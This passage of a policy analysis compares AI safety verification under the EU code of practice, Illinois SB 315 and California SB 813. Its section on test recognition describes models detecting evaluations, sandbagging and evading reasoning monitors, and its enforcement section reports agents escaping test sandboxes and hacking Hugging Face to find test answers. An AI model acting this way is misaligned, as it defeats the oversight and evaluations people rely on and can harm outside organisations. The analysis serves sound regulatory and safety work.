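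The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot aren't on the list. Many of the signatories are smaller companies that probably don't build the most capable models, so the total is a poor measure of how many frontier developers have accepted the safety chapter.

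### Legal effect

Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that companies can use the code to show compliance. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported, when the first companies signed, that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

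Unlike a harmonised standard such as EN 18286, the code does not give companies that follow it a presumption of conformity. According to its opening page, adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The code is also meant to be temporary. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that companies can rely on it only until European standards for these models take effect.

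Nobody issues a certificate under the code. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, receives the developer's documents and can ask for more.

### A list and a search

The four listed risks are:

- **Weapons:** help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents.
- **Loss of control:** people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
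- **Cyber offence:** help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

To find other risks, the developer starts from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code suggests examples, from major accidents to the concentration of power. It also lists possible sources of risk, such as a model's ability to work without supervision or a tendency to collude with other models. The developer must consider past incidents, near misses and its own monitoring, along with any relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific panel. The Office can therefore bring a new hazard to every signatory's attention without amending the code.

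The developer then decides which of these risks are systemic, and it can exclude a serious harm at this step. The code lists public mental health as an example, and some people become emotionally dependent on chatbots. But a developer could argue that this risk isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities, because weaker models cause it too. The developer must tell the AI Office how it searched for risks, but the code doesn't explicitly require the developer to give a reason for each risk it excludes. ISO/IEC 27001 is stricter, because a company must justify every listed control it leaves out.

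### A listed risk: cyberattacks

A hypothetical developer is preparing to release a model that writes software. The developer must assess the risk of cyber offence because it is on the code's list of risks. Its staff first write scenarios. In one, a criminal gang uses the model to find an unknown flaw in hospital software and locks the records of forty hospitals in one night.

Next, the developer defines risk tiers. For a listed risk, the tiers must be measurable and describe what the model can do, and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer decides that a model reaches the top tier if it can break into at least 25 of 50 well-defended practice networks without human help. The developer also needs a safety margin, because the model may improve after release, the tests may understate its abilities and safeguards may fail. It chooses to treat a model that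 can break into 20 networks as having reached the top tier.

In a first run, the model breaks into 14. The code requires evaluators to try to bring out the model's full ability, with at least the skills and resources of the attackers in the scenario. The evaluators give the model better tools and more computing time, and retrain it not to refuse. It now breaks into 21, which is over the developer's limit.

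A signatory may release a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The developer therefore limits the riskiest functions to customers whose identity it has checked, adds filters, has a red team try to get around both, and then repeats the assessment. The code requires an "appropriate" margin but does not specify its size. With a slightly smaller margin and a limit of 22, the developer could have released the model on the original result, without these safeguards.

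The rules on theft of the model are much more specific. The developer must protect it against attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must encrypt the stored model to a stated strength and check at least every six months who has access, or use other measures that achieve the same aims. An auditor could check this part much as they would check a company's controls under ISO/IEC 27001.

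### An unlisted risk: a bank run

The same developer also sells an assistant that manages household savings. During the search for other risks, someone asks what would happen if every copy reacted to a rumour in the same way. The code lists economic security as an example. The risk could plausibly count as systemic because it comes from a model that can move money unsupervised, and because it could affect banks in several countries within minutes.

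In the developer's scenario, a false news report claims that a bank is about to freeze withdrawals. Copies of the assistant manage the savings of 200,000 of the bank's customers, with €10,000 each, or €2 billion in total. Tiers based on ability don't fit this risk well, because the danger is that the copies all act alike. The code allows other criteria for risks outside the list when tiers are unsuitable. The developer decides that no more than 5% of the assistants may move money within an hour of the report, which would take at most €100 million out of the bank.

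The developer simulates 1,000 households, and 620 of the assistants move the money. At the real bank, the same share would move €1.24 billion. The developer changes the assistant so that it asks its owner before any large transfer, then runs the simulation again. This time 30 assistants move the money, equivalent to €60 million, and the developer accepts the risk.

Another team could repeat the simulation and would probably get a similar result. Judging whether 5% is a sensible limit would be much harder, because that depends on how much cash the bank can raise in an hour. A banking supervisor would know, and the code suggests expert interviews as a source of information, but it lets the developer choose the methods. The code also requires an estimate of probability, but with no history of such events, the developer might just write "unlikely", which the code permits.

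The biggest weakness comes earlier. If nobody had thought of the rumour, the developer's report could have looked just as complete.

### What an outsider could verify

| Step | What an outsider could check | What rests on judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | The four listed risks are there; the developer consulted the required sources | Whether the search missed something; which risks to drop |
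| Scenarios | Each risk has at least one | Whether they are realistic and varied enough |
| Tiers or other criteria | They existed before the test, and the tiers are measurable | Where to draw the line |
| Safety margin | Its size, and whether the developer applied it | Whether it is large enough |
| Model evaluations | The same test gives the same result; the testers had enough time and access | Whether the test resembles the real danger |
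| Safeguards | How often a red team gets past them | How much remaining risk to accept |
| Report to the AI Office | It arrived on time with all the required contents | Whether the argument justifies release |
| Incident reports | The dates match the developer's records | Whether an event was serious; what caused it |

The report, which the code calls a Model Report, should reach the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. It has to justify releasing the model and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the Office can read what the model did as well as its score. But the developer can release the model without the Office approving the report, whereas a British offshore operator has to wait until the regulator accepts its safety case.

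Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that providers still decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing. She argues that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions, and proposes a public taxonomy to make the choices visible. Her objection is partly too strong for companies that signed the code, since they must justify their acceptance criteria to the AI Office and record key decisions. It is fairer when applied to public disclosure, because signatories have to publish only summaries of their reports, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

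Outside evaluators must normally test the model too. The code defines them as financially independent of the developer and free from its control, but doesn't specify how large a fee would create dependence. They should get access to the version with the fewest safeguards and to the model's written reasoning where appropriate. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. The developer picks the evaluator but has to explain its choice.

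A developer doesn't need outside testing for a model that is no riskier than one already assessed. It can also go ahead without it if it fails to find a qualified evaluator, as long as it searched early enough and allows for the extra uncertainty. This second exception could matter because governments also influence who gets access to models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that in September 2026 the White House asked both companies not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them.

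### How developers' frameworks compare

The code requires each signatory to write a safety framework, a document that explains how the company identifies severe risks, sets thresholds and decides on safeguards. Many companies had already published one, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says at least 12 had published or announced one by November 2025. These frameworks focused on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, which roughly match three of the code's four listed risks. Manipulation, the fourth, was not a main subject, although some developers considered additional risks.

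*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from risk-management standards for AI and for industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, because people may expect AI companies to provide as much assurance as those industries do. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a company has broken any of its commitments, because the criteria don't come from the code.

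Frameworks have improved since then. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the EU and US approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. The missing thresholds are the most relevant to the code, which requires measurable tiers for every listed risk.

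A direct comparison with the code would be more useful than either of these studies. Researchers could score each framework on whether it covers manipulation, defines a tier the model hasn't reached, or explains its safety margin. But they would see only the published versions, while the AI Office gets the full text, so anything missing from a public version may still be in the full one.

### When a model recognises the test

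All of the evaluations rely on a model behaving the same way in tests as in use. In 2015 US regulators accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A language model can end up doing something similar without anyone programming it to, because tests often look artificial. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document published with the model in November 2026, reports more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

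The effect on a test result can be large. Let p be the share of real conversations in which a model gives dangerous help, and r the share of test conversations that it recognises as tests. If it always behaves well when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in use, the failure rate in the test is:

p × (1 − r)

With p at 1% and r at 90%, the measured failure rate is 0.1%, so evaluators would expect 3 failures in 3,000 test conversations instead of 30. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. If the model recognised every test, no number of clean results would show how it behaves with customers.

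Evaluators who knew r could correct the result by dividing it by 1 − r. To estimate r, they can count how often the model mentions a test in its written reasoning, but it may recognise other tests without mentioning them. If it mentioned a test in only half of the conversations, the corrected estimate would be 0.2%, still a fifth of the true rate.

The equivalent problem in tests of dangerous abilities is sandbagging, when a model deliberately performs below its ability. For example, the model that broke into 21 practice networks might have been able to break into 30.

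The code covers both problems. Its definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and underperforming on it. Evaluators must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise this risk, such as retraining the model or changing its instructions and tools. They must also ensure that results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test, which they can support by documenting how the test environment differs from real use. The developer must keep monitoring the model after release. The safety margin should allow for tests that understate the model's abilities.

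An auditor could confirm that evaluators had done all this, but the code doesn't limit how often a model may recognise its tests, or how far a developer may rely on the results if it does. Tests built from real conversations, with personal details removed, would be harder to recognise. They would work for common requests, but evaluators have to invent scenarios such as a plot to release a virus. Monitoring has a similar gap, since it catches frequent failures long before rare ones.

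A certificate based on such tests could therefore record how a particular version of a model behaved under stated conditions. A claim about how the model behaves in use would need other support, such as safeguards that work whether or not the model cooperates.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself, order corrections and impose fines. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

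In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The code also covers these subjects, so signatories should have had most of the answers on file.

The harder case had begun on 9 July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, an agent used an unknown flaw to get from the test environment to the internet, then attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to find the solutions to the test. Anthropic later reviewed more than 140,000 of its test runs and found three in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems, because a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet.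 Cyber offence and loss of control are both on the code's list of risks, yet the harm came from the tests that developers use to measure such risks. The code requires isolated test environments, but that requirement didn't prevent these failures.

Whether the Act covers such tests is disputed. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that four members of the European Parliament say the current rules don't apply to research, testing or development. The Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The code supports a broad reading of the Act, since its signatories accept duties throughout a model's life, including development before release. But a voluntary code can't extend the law, so a court may have to decide.

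Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. The limit is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. These deadlines don't help much if the developer hasn't noticed the incident. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed reports, but told journalists in November that these gave no overall picture. She added that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

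The Commission sent both companies further questions on 6 November. By early December it was planning formal proceedings against them, which could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially it had only requested information and had not found a breach or fined anyone. The maximum fine is the same as for high-risk AI.

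Staffing may limit enforcement more than the fines do. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July. The whole office has about 125. The experts who led the drafting had recommended 100 people for the AI safety unit and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole. The EU also waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after US export-control orders. The Office's own tests could do the most to expose a weak safety margin or a missed hazard, but they require specialists and access to the model.

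## Audits of frontier developers in Illinois and verification bodies in California

Illinois will use outside auditors for much of the checking that the EU leaves to the AI Office. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's AI safety law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. From January 2028, it will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether they comply with it. The law builds on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which rely on developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the audit as a significant step beyond both laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents it as part of a broader shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

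California's SB 813, which came two months later, sets up a way for the state to approve auditors but doesn't require any developer to hire one. Illinois has made audits compulsory before there is an established profession to carry them out, whereas California is trying to build that profession first.

### Whom and what the Illinois law covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The audit requirement applies only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with an equally capable model but little revenue would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but would not need a safety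 framework or an auditor.

The framework and the audit are about "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
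- acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Risks from information that is already public in a similar form don't count.

This list is much shorter than the EU code's. If a criminal gang closely directed a model while it locked the records of forty hospitals, the attack might not count, because people were supervising the model. A bank run caused by thousands of savings assistants reacting to the same rumour fits none of the three categories. A chatbot that harms vulnerable users one at a time doesn't fit either, because the deaths wouldn't come from a single incident. A developer could pass its Illinois audit without having considered any of these cases.

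### What the framework must contain

From January 2028, a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects. It must explain how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, uses outside evaluators, and manages risks from its internal use of models. It must also cover the standards the developer draws on, the security of unreleased model weights, incident response, internal governance, and how the developer updates the framework.

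The law requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject but mostly sets no minimum standard. For example, a developer has to explain its thresholds but chooses where to set them. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

The rules on internal use cover work that customers never see. OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own testing, which a law limited to released products might not have covered. Illinois also requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

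### The auditor's powers and duties

An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting technical experts in frontier model safety. The law doesn't require a licence or an exam, so an accounting firm could probably qualify by bringing in specialists. Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase is much less specific here than in accounting because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, nobody has yet produced detailed, widely accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI.

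The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still picks the auditor and can switch auditors the next year, which is how lenient auditors won business in Gujarat. The law sets no limit on how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. According to Brundage and colleagues, other fields typically use a benchmark of 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. To keep every client below 15%, an auditor would need at least seven clients, and there are few frontier developers.

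The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the law. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions make sense for a company with valuable secrets, but they could make the audit hard to check afterwards, because an auditor without notes can't easily show how she reached her conclusions. The law doesn't expressly entitle her to test a model or interview staff, so she might have to argue that the audit requires it.

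In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority, and disclose the audit's methods, team and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report.

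The law doesn't define substantial compliance, and an auditor can't determine it just by counting how often a developer kept its commitments. A developer might promise a biological-weapons test before every release but skip it for one release out of fifteen. An auditor could reasonably find substantial compliance if that release was a minor update, but the finding should be different if it was the developer's most powerful new model.

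The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes what it removed and why. The law is unclear about whether officials can see the redacted passages. The clause on state access gives them the report "with redactions", but another clause exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public-records requests. A developer might therefore be able to withhold the most sensitive findings from both the state and the public.

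### Auditing a company against its own promises

Much of the audit compares the developer's conduct with a document that the developer wrote, so vague wording protects the company, as it could have with the payroll company's code-review policy. Two companies might both test whether a model could help someone make a virus more dangerous. The first company's framework bars the sale of any model that completes more than 20 of 100 expert tasks until outside biologists have spent four weeks attacking its safeguards. In its framework, the second company promises to "consider appropriate evaluations and apply proportionate mitigations".

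Both companies release a model that completes 35 tasks. The first company cuts the biologists' time to three weeks, which breaks its own framework. The auditor reports the deviation, and the attorney general can seek a civil penalty because this is a violation. The second company gets a better report even though it hires no biologists, because its managers judged the existing filters proportionate and recorded this in the minutes.

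A good auditor wouldn't accept the second framework, because the audit covers the law's requirements as well as the company's promises, and the law requires the developer to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds. She could report that "appropriate evaluations" doesn't describe this. But the company could fix that by setting its threshold at 90 tasks out of 100. She would then have little ground to object, because the company chooses its own limit, as under ISO/IEC 42001.

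Some things discourage weak or incomplete frameworks. Anyone can compare the published frameworks, and a threshold of 90 would attract attention if a competitor's were 20. Companies that have signed the EU code need measurable tiers anyway. The Illinois law also protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger, even one not covered in the framework. They can report anonymously inside the company, which must give them monthly updates and normally share the reports with its directors every quarter. An auditor looking for hazards missing from the framework could start with those reports.

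The penalties are small, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue, and a bad audit report doesn't stop the company from selling its models.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The document also describes two stricter proposals from June 2026. Anthropic proposed that independent evaluators review a developer's risk report and publish any disagreement with its conclusions. Under a draft federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, licensed auditors would examine large developers twice a year and assess both whether their frameworks are adequate and whether the developers follow them. Under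 either proposal, the auditor could object to the threshold of 90. Illinois would let developers follow a federal law instead of its own if the federal requirements, including those on audits, were substantially equivalent or stricter.

### California's approved auditors

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The law gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organisations", which are auditors that the agency recognises as having expertise in assessing AI risks. This is closer to accreditation than to certification because the state judges the auditor, and it must publish a statement that it isn't endorsing any AI system.

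An applicant must show its qualifications and set out the benchmarks, metrics and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical staff, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether it is free from its clients' control. A verification body may charge clients reasonable market rates, but, as in Illinois, the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing a verification body for reasons such as misrepresentations in an audit report or lapses in cybersecurity. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise on standards.

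A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported when Newsom signed both bills.

The Assembly committee found that earlier versions of four California bills, including SB 53, would have required audits, but none of these requirements became law. Business groups had objected that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and had no proper standards for its work or conduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who may audit and what standards they must apply. SB 813 starts with rules about who may audit.

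It does much less about the second. The version before the committee in July would have created a commission to write two tiers of standards, one for minimum compliance and an "advanced" one for systems that far exceed it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners couldn't know enough about healthcare, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The final law has no commission and no advanced standard. Each approved organisation will use its own methods, within whatever criteria the agency sets, so two of them could reach different verdicts on the same model.

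TechNet, a trade association that opposed SB 813, pointed to a similar proposal for verification organisations in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. It warned that developers could face several incompatible sets of "best practices".

### The legal shield that California dropped

The first version of SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence against claims for injury and property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury called this defence a "certification shield".

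The Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving application, uses it in its cars anyway, and kills a pedestrian. The family's chances in court would have changed with each version of the bill:

| Version | Legal effect of a certificate or audit | The family's claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | A complete defence, except for intentional misconduct | Fails, even if the company was negligent |
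| May 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, unless evidence shows otherwise | Needs evidence to overcome the presumption in any claim against the developer |
| January 2026 | No special effect | Depends on ordinary negligence law |
| September 2026 (final) | An audit is relevant evidence but not conclusive | The court weighs the audit with everything else |

Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the defence after the committee criticised it. The weaker presumption appears in the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By January 2026, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer listed it among the bill's provisions. An amendment in July set the final wording on evidence.

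The argument for legal protection is that developers with no legal duty to commission an audit need a reason to do so, since audits cost money and may uncover embarrassing problems. Fathom, which sponsored the bill and hoped to become a certifier, argued that expert bodies could keep standards up to date as the technology changed, and that the bill would align business incentives with lower legal risk. A group of academics and civil society experts also supported the 2025 version, arguing that ordinary government agencies struggle to regulate a technology whose abilities are hard to forecast, and that independent experts could adapt faster while remaining accountable to the state.

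The Consumer Attorneys of California replied that courts already consider whether a company followed good safety standards. A developer could use a rigorous certificate to show that it had been careful. The shield would therefore have mattered most to developers with the least rigorous certificates. The Judiciary Committee added that certifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards. Companies that use certified AI would also have a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about a danger might later count as evidence of intent.

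The critics had the better case, because people sue over harm that has already happened, and with AI the cause will often be a hazard the certifier never considered. The original shield would have protected the developer even then. The presumption was easier to defend because a family could still have challenged it with evidence, though getting evidence from inside an AI company is expensive.

Without the shield, however, it isn't obvious why a developer would pay for an audit that nobody requires, and in January 2026 TechNet complained that the bill now lacked "clear incentives". Demand could come from Illinois, where a developer that needs an auditor might choose one that California has approved, if only because it would look better.

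### How much an audit can rule out

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of work, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor can see and how far she has to trust the company.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What she could still miss | Feasible |
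| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system through an interface, plus some internal documents | Obvious dangerous abilities; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the workings of key models, samples of logs, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
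| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large hidden training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

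The last column gives forecasts from January 2026, and those for the two highest levels assumed large investments soon.

If a developer secretly trained a version of its model without safeguards for internal use, an AAL-1 auditor would test the public version and take the company's word that nothing else mattered. An AAL-2 auditor would see some records of the company's computer use and might notice something odd, but would have to assume those records were typical. An AAL-3 auditor could compare total computing time with the known training runs and find a large gap. If the company had falsified its records, exposing the secret training would require the hardware checks of AAL-4.

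Honest companies can also mislead an auditor. Brundage and colleagues describe "abstraction errors", in which a correct finding about one part of a company is mistaken for a finding about the whole. An auditor might show that the public chatbot is well guarded but miss an internal tool with far broader permissions, or test a system the week before engineers loosen one of its filters. A company may also protect its public service well but leave the stored model weights exposed to thieves, who could then run the model without the tested safeguards. That is why audits at the higher levels cover the whole company and continue after the first report.

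Audits that provide more confidence cost more. Very roughly, an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues rate the best current practice as AAL-1 and count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first examples. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Some of these researchers work for organisations that would benefit from more auditing, including Fathom, but they openly acknowledge how little today's audits can rule out.

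The AAL scale predates the Illinois law, and the audit the law requires doesn't fit neatly into any of its levels. The audit resembles AAL-2 in scope because it covers governance, security and internal use as well as released models. But the law guarantees access only to "materials" and doesn't require the auditor to test anything. An auditor who only read documents would fall short even of AAL-1, which includes independent tests for dangerous abilities. One who reran some of the company's tests, interviewed staff from several departments and examined training logs could reach AAL-2. Readers will have to check each report's methods section to see which kind of audit it was.

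AAL-3 seems unattainable under this law, because that level requires years of continuous access and funding from a source other than the audited company. So the Illinois audits will probably catch carelessness more often than skilful lying. However, the law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and its employee protections give insiders a safer way to expose such statements.

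These cost estimates make the penalties look even weaker. The maximum penalty for a developer's first skipped audit is $1 million, about what a thorough audit might cost. Most large companies would still rather pay for an audit than explain to customers why they didn't have one, but they could choose a cheap one.

### Private certificates and insurance

Insurance could supply the incentive that California's law lacks. The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that combines certification with insurance, wrote AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents. Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work for AIUC, cite the company's underwriting work as an example of how insurers could offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. Some insurers exclude harm caused by AI because they have too little data to price it.

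An insurer that certifies its own customers has a reason to be strict that TRUSTe never had, because it pays when a certified product fails. It also learns from claims. If several customers' agents start issuing refunds to fraudsters, the insurer can add a test for that at the next renewal, even if nobody thought of it when writing the standard. But a young insurer needs customers, and lenient certification brings in premiums immediately, while the claims may take years to arrive.

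The insurer also has no financial stake in losses above the policy limit. If a policy pays out at most $20 million and an agent causes $1 billion of damage, the insurer bears 2% of the loss. The insurer therefore has good reason to check for refund fraud and other common, moderately expensive failures, but much less reason to spend months looking for the rare disasters that the Illinois law is meant to prevent.

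## How the cases compare, with a sample requirement for AI developers

An auditor needs a requirement to check a company against, no matter how she is paid. The eight cases differ a lot in who writes that requirement and what happens to a company that doesn't meet it.

| Case | Object of the check | What defines the harm | Who sets the threshold | Who checks | Evidence | Result of failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
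| GDPR, Article 25 | How a system handles personal data | Risks to people's rights and freedoms, found through a closed list of principles | The company, though a regulator can later disagree | A regulator, often after a breach | Settings, design records, risk assessments | Orders and fines |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Security management system | Loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | The company | A certifier the company pays | Documents, interviews, sampled records | Corrections; at worst, no certificate |
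| Functional safety | A safety function and how engineers built it | Physical injury | The standard, once the company has rated the hazard | An assessor independent of the project | Hazard analysis, design, test results | A recommendation to reject |
| Gujarat's pollution audits | A factory's pollution | Legal limits for each pollutant | The state | An auditor the factory hires; under the reform, one assigned at random | Measurements, some of them repeated under the reform | For the worst polluters, closure or no electricity |
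| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management system | The company's objectives and its impact assessment | The company | A certifier the company pays | Documents, interviews, sampled records | Corrections; at worst, no certificate |
| EN 18286 | Quality management system for high-risk AI | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | The provider | Usually the provider; sometimes a notified body | The provider's files | No presumption of conformity; fines for breaching the AI Act |
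| EU code of practice | Risk management for the most capable models | Four listed risks and an open search | The developer | The AI Office and outside evaluators | Reports, sample outputs, model tests | Questions, tests by the AI Office, fines |
| Illinois audit | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident of a listed kind | The law for severity; the developer for dangerous capabilities | An auditor the developer picks | Internal documents | A published finding; penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |

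California has no row because its law covers the approval of auditors and doesn't require any developer to pass a check.

In six of the eight cases, the company under examination sets at least part of the threshold it has to meet. The exceptions are functional safety, where the threshold limits dangerous failures per hour, and Gujarat, where it limits the concentration of a pollutant. There is no agreed unit for measuring manipulation or loss of control. A regulator could still limit a model's score on a narrow test, such as the share of practice networks it can break into, but would have to defend the choice of test as well as the limit.

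The four AI arrangements don't require developers to get outside permission before release, except for high-risk systems that need a notified body's approval. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if a developer's answers to its questions are insufficient, but by then customers may have been using the model for months. The developer's own decision to release a model is therefore the most important one to get right.

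### What can stand in for a list of data types

Privacy law can start from personal data. The AI arrangements use five substitutes, often in combination.

| Substitute | What it covers | What it misses | What an auditor can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazards found for a defined use | Failures in known settings | Uses that nobody foresaw | Each hazard has a rating, a limit and a test |
| A legal list of rights | Unfair or intrusive treatment, even by a product that works | Harms that infringe no listed right | Each right has an entry, but not easily whether an interference is justified |
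| A risk list with an open search | Named severe risks and whatever the search finds | Risks the search overlooks or drops | The listed risks are there and a search took place |
| A severity threshold | Disasters above a set size | Many small harms; disasters of an unlisted kind | The size of a past disaster, but only a forecast of a future one |
| The organisation's own assessment | Potentially anything | Whatever the organisation overlooks or rates too low | The assessment exists and follows the organisation's method |

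Suppose a general-purpose model keeps recommending an outdated encryption library to people who ask for help with code. Over a year, 30,000 small firms build the same weakness into their websites, and then criminals discover it.

A company that sells a coding assistant based on the model has a defined use to analyse, and bad security advice is an obvious hazard of that use. The model's developer has no such defined use to start from. A list of rights includes privacy, but someone would have to trace the harm from a software library through a website to a customer. The EU code lists cyber offence, but that concerns help for attackers, and this model was helping the victims. The code's open search could identify the problem, since its examples include privacy and critical sectors. The Illinois law wouldn't cover it even if the damage passed $1 billion, because the model didn't help with a weapon,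 commit a crime unsupervised or evade control. The developer's own assessment would include it only if someone there had thought of it.

The broadest substitutes are mostly the hardest to check. For a general-purpose model, the best choice is probably a short list of risks that every developer must assess, plus an open search for others. The developer should record every risk it considers and rejects in that search, with reasons. The EU code doesn't explicitly require such a record, but it would at least let an auditor challenge the rejections. In the encryption case, she might find the entry "outdated security advice: rejected, users should check their own code" and ask how many users actually check their code.

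### A sample requirement for releasing a model

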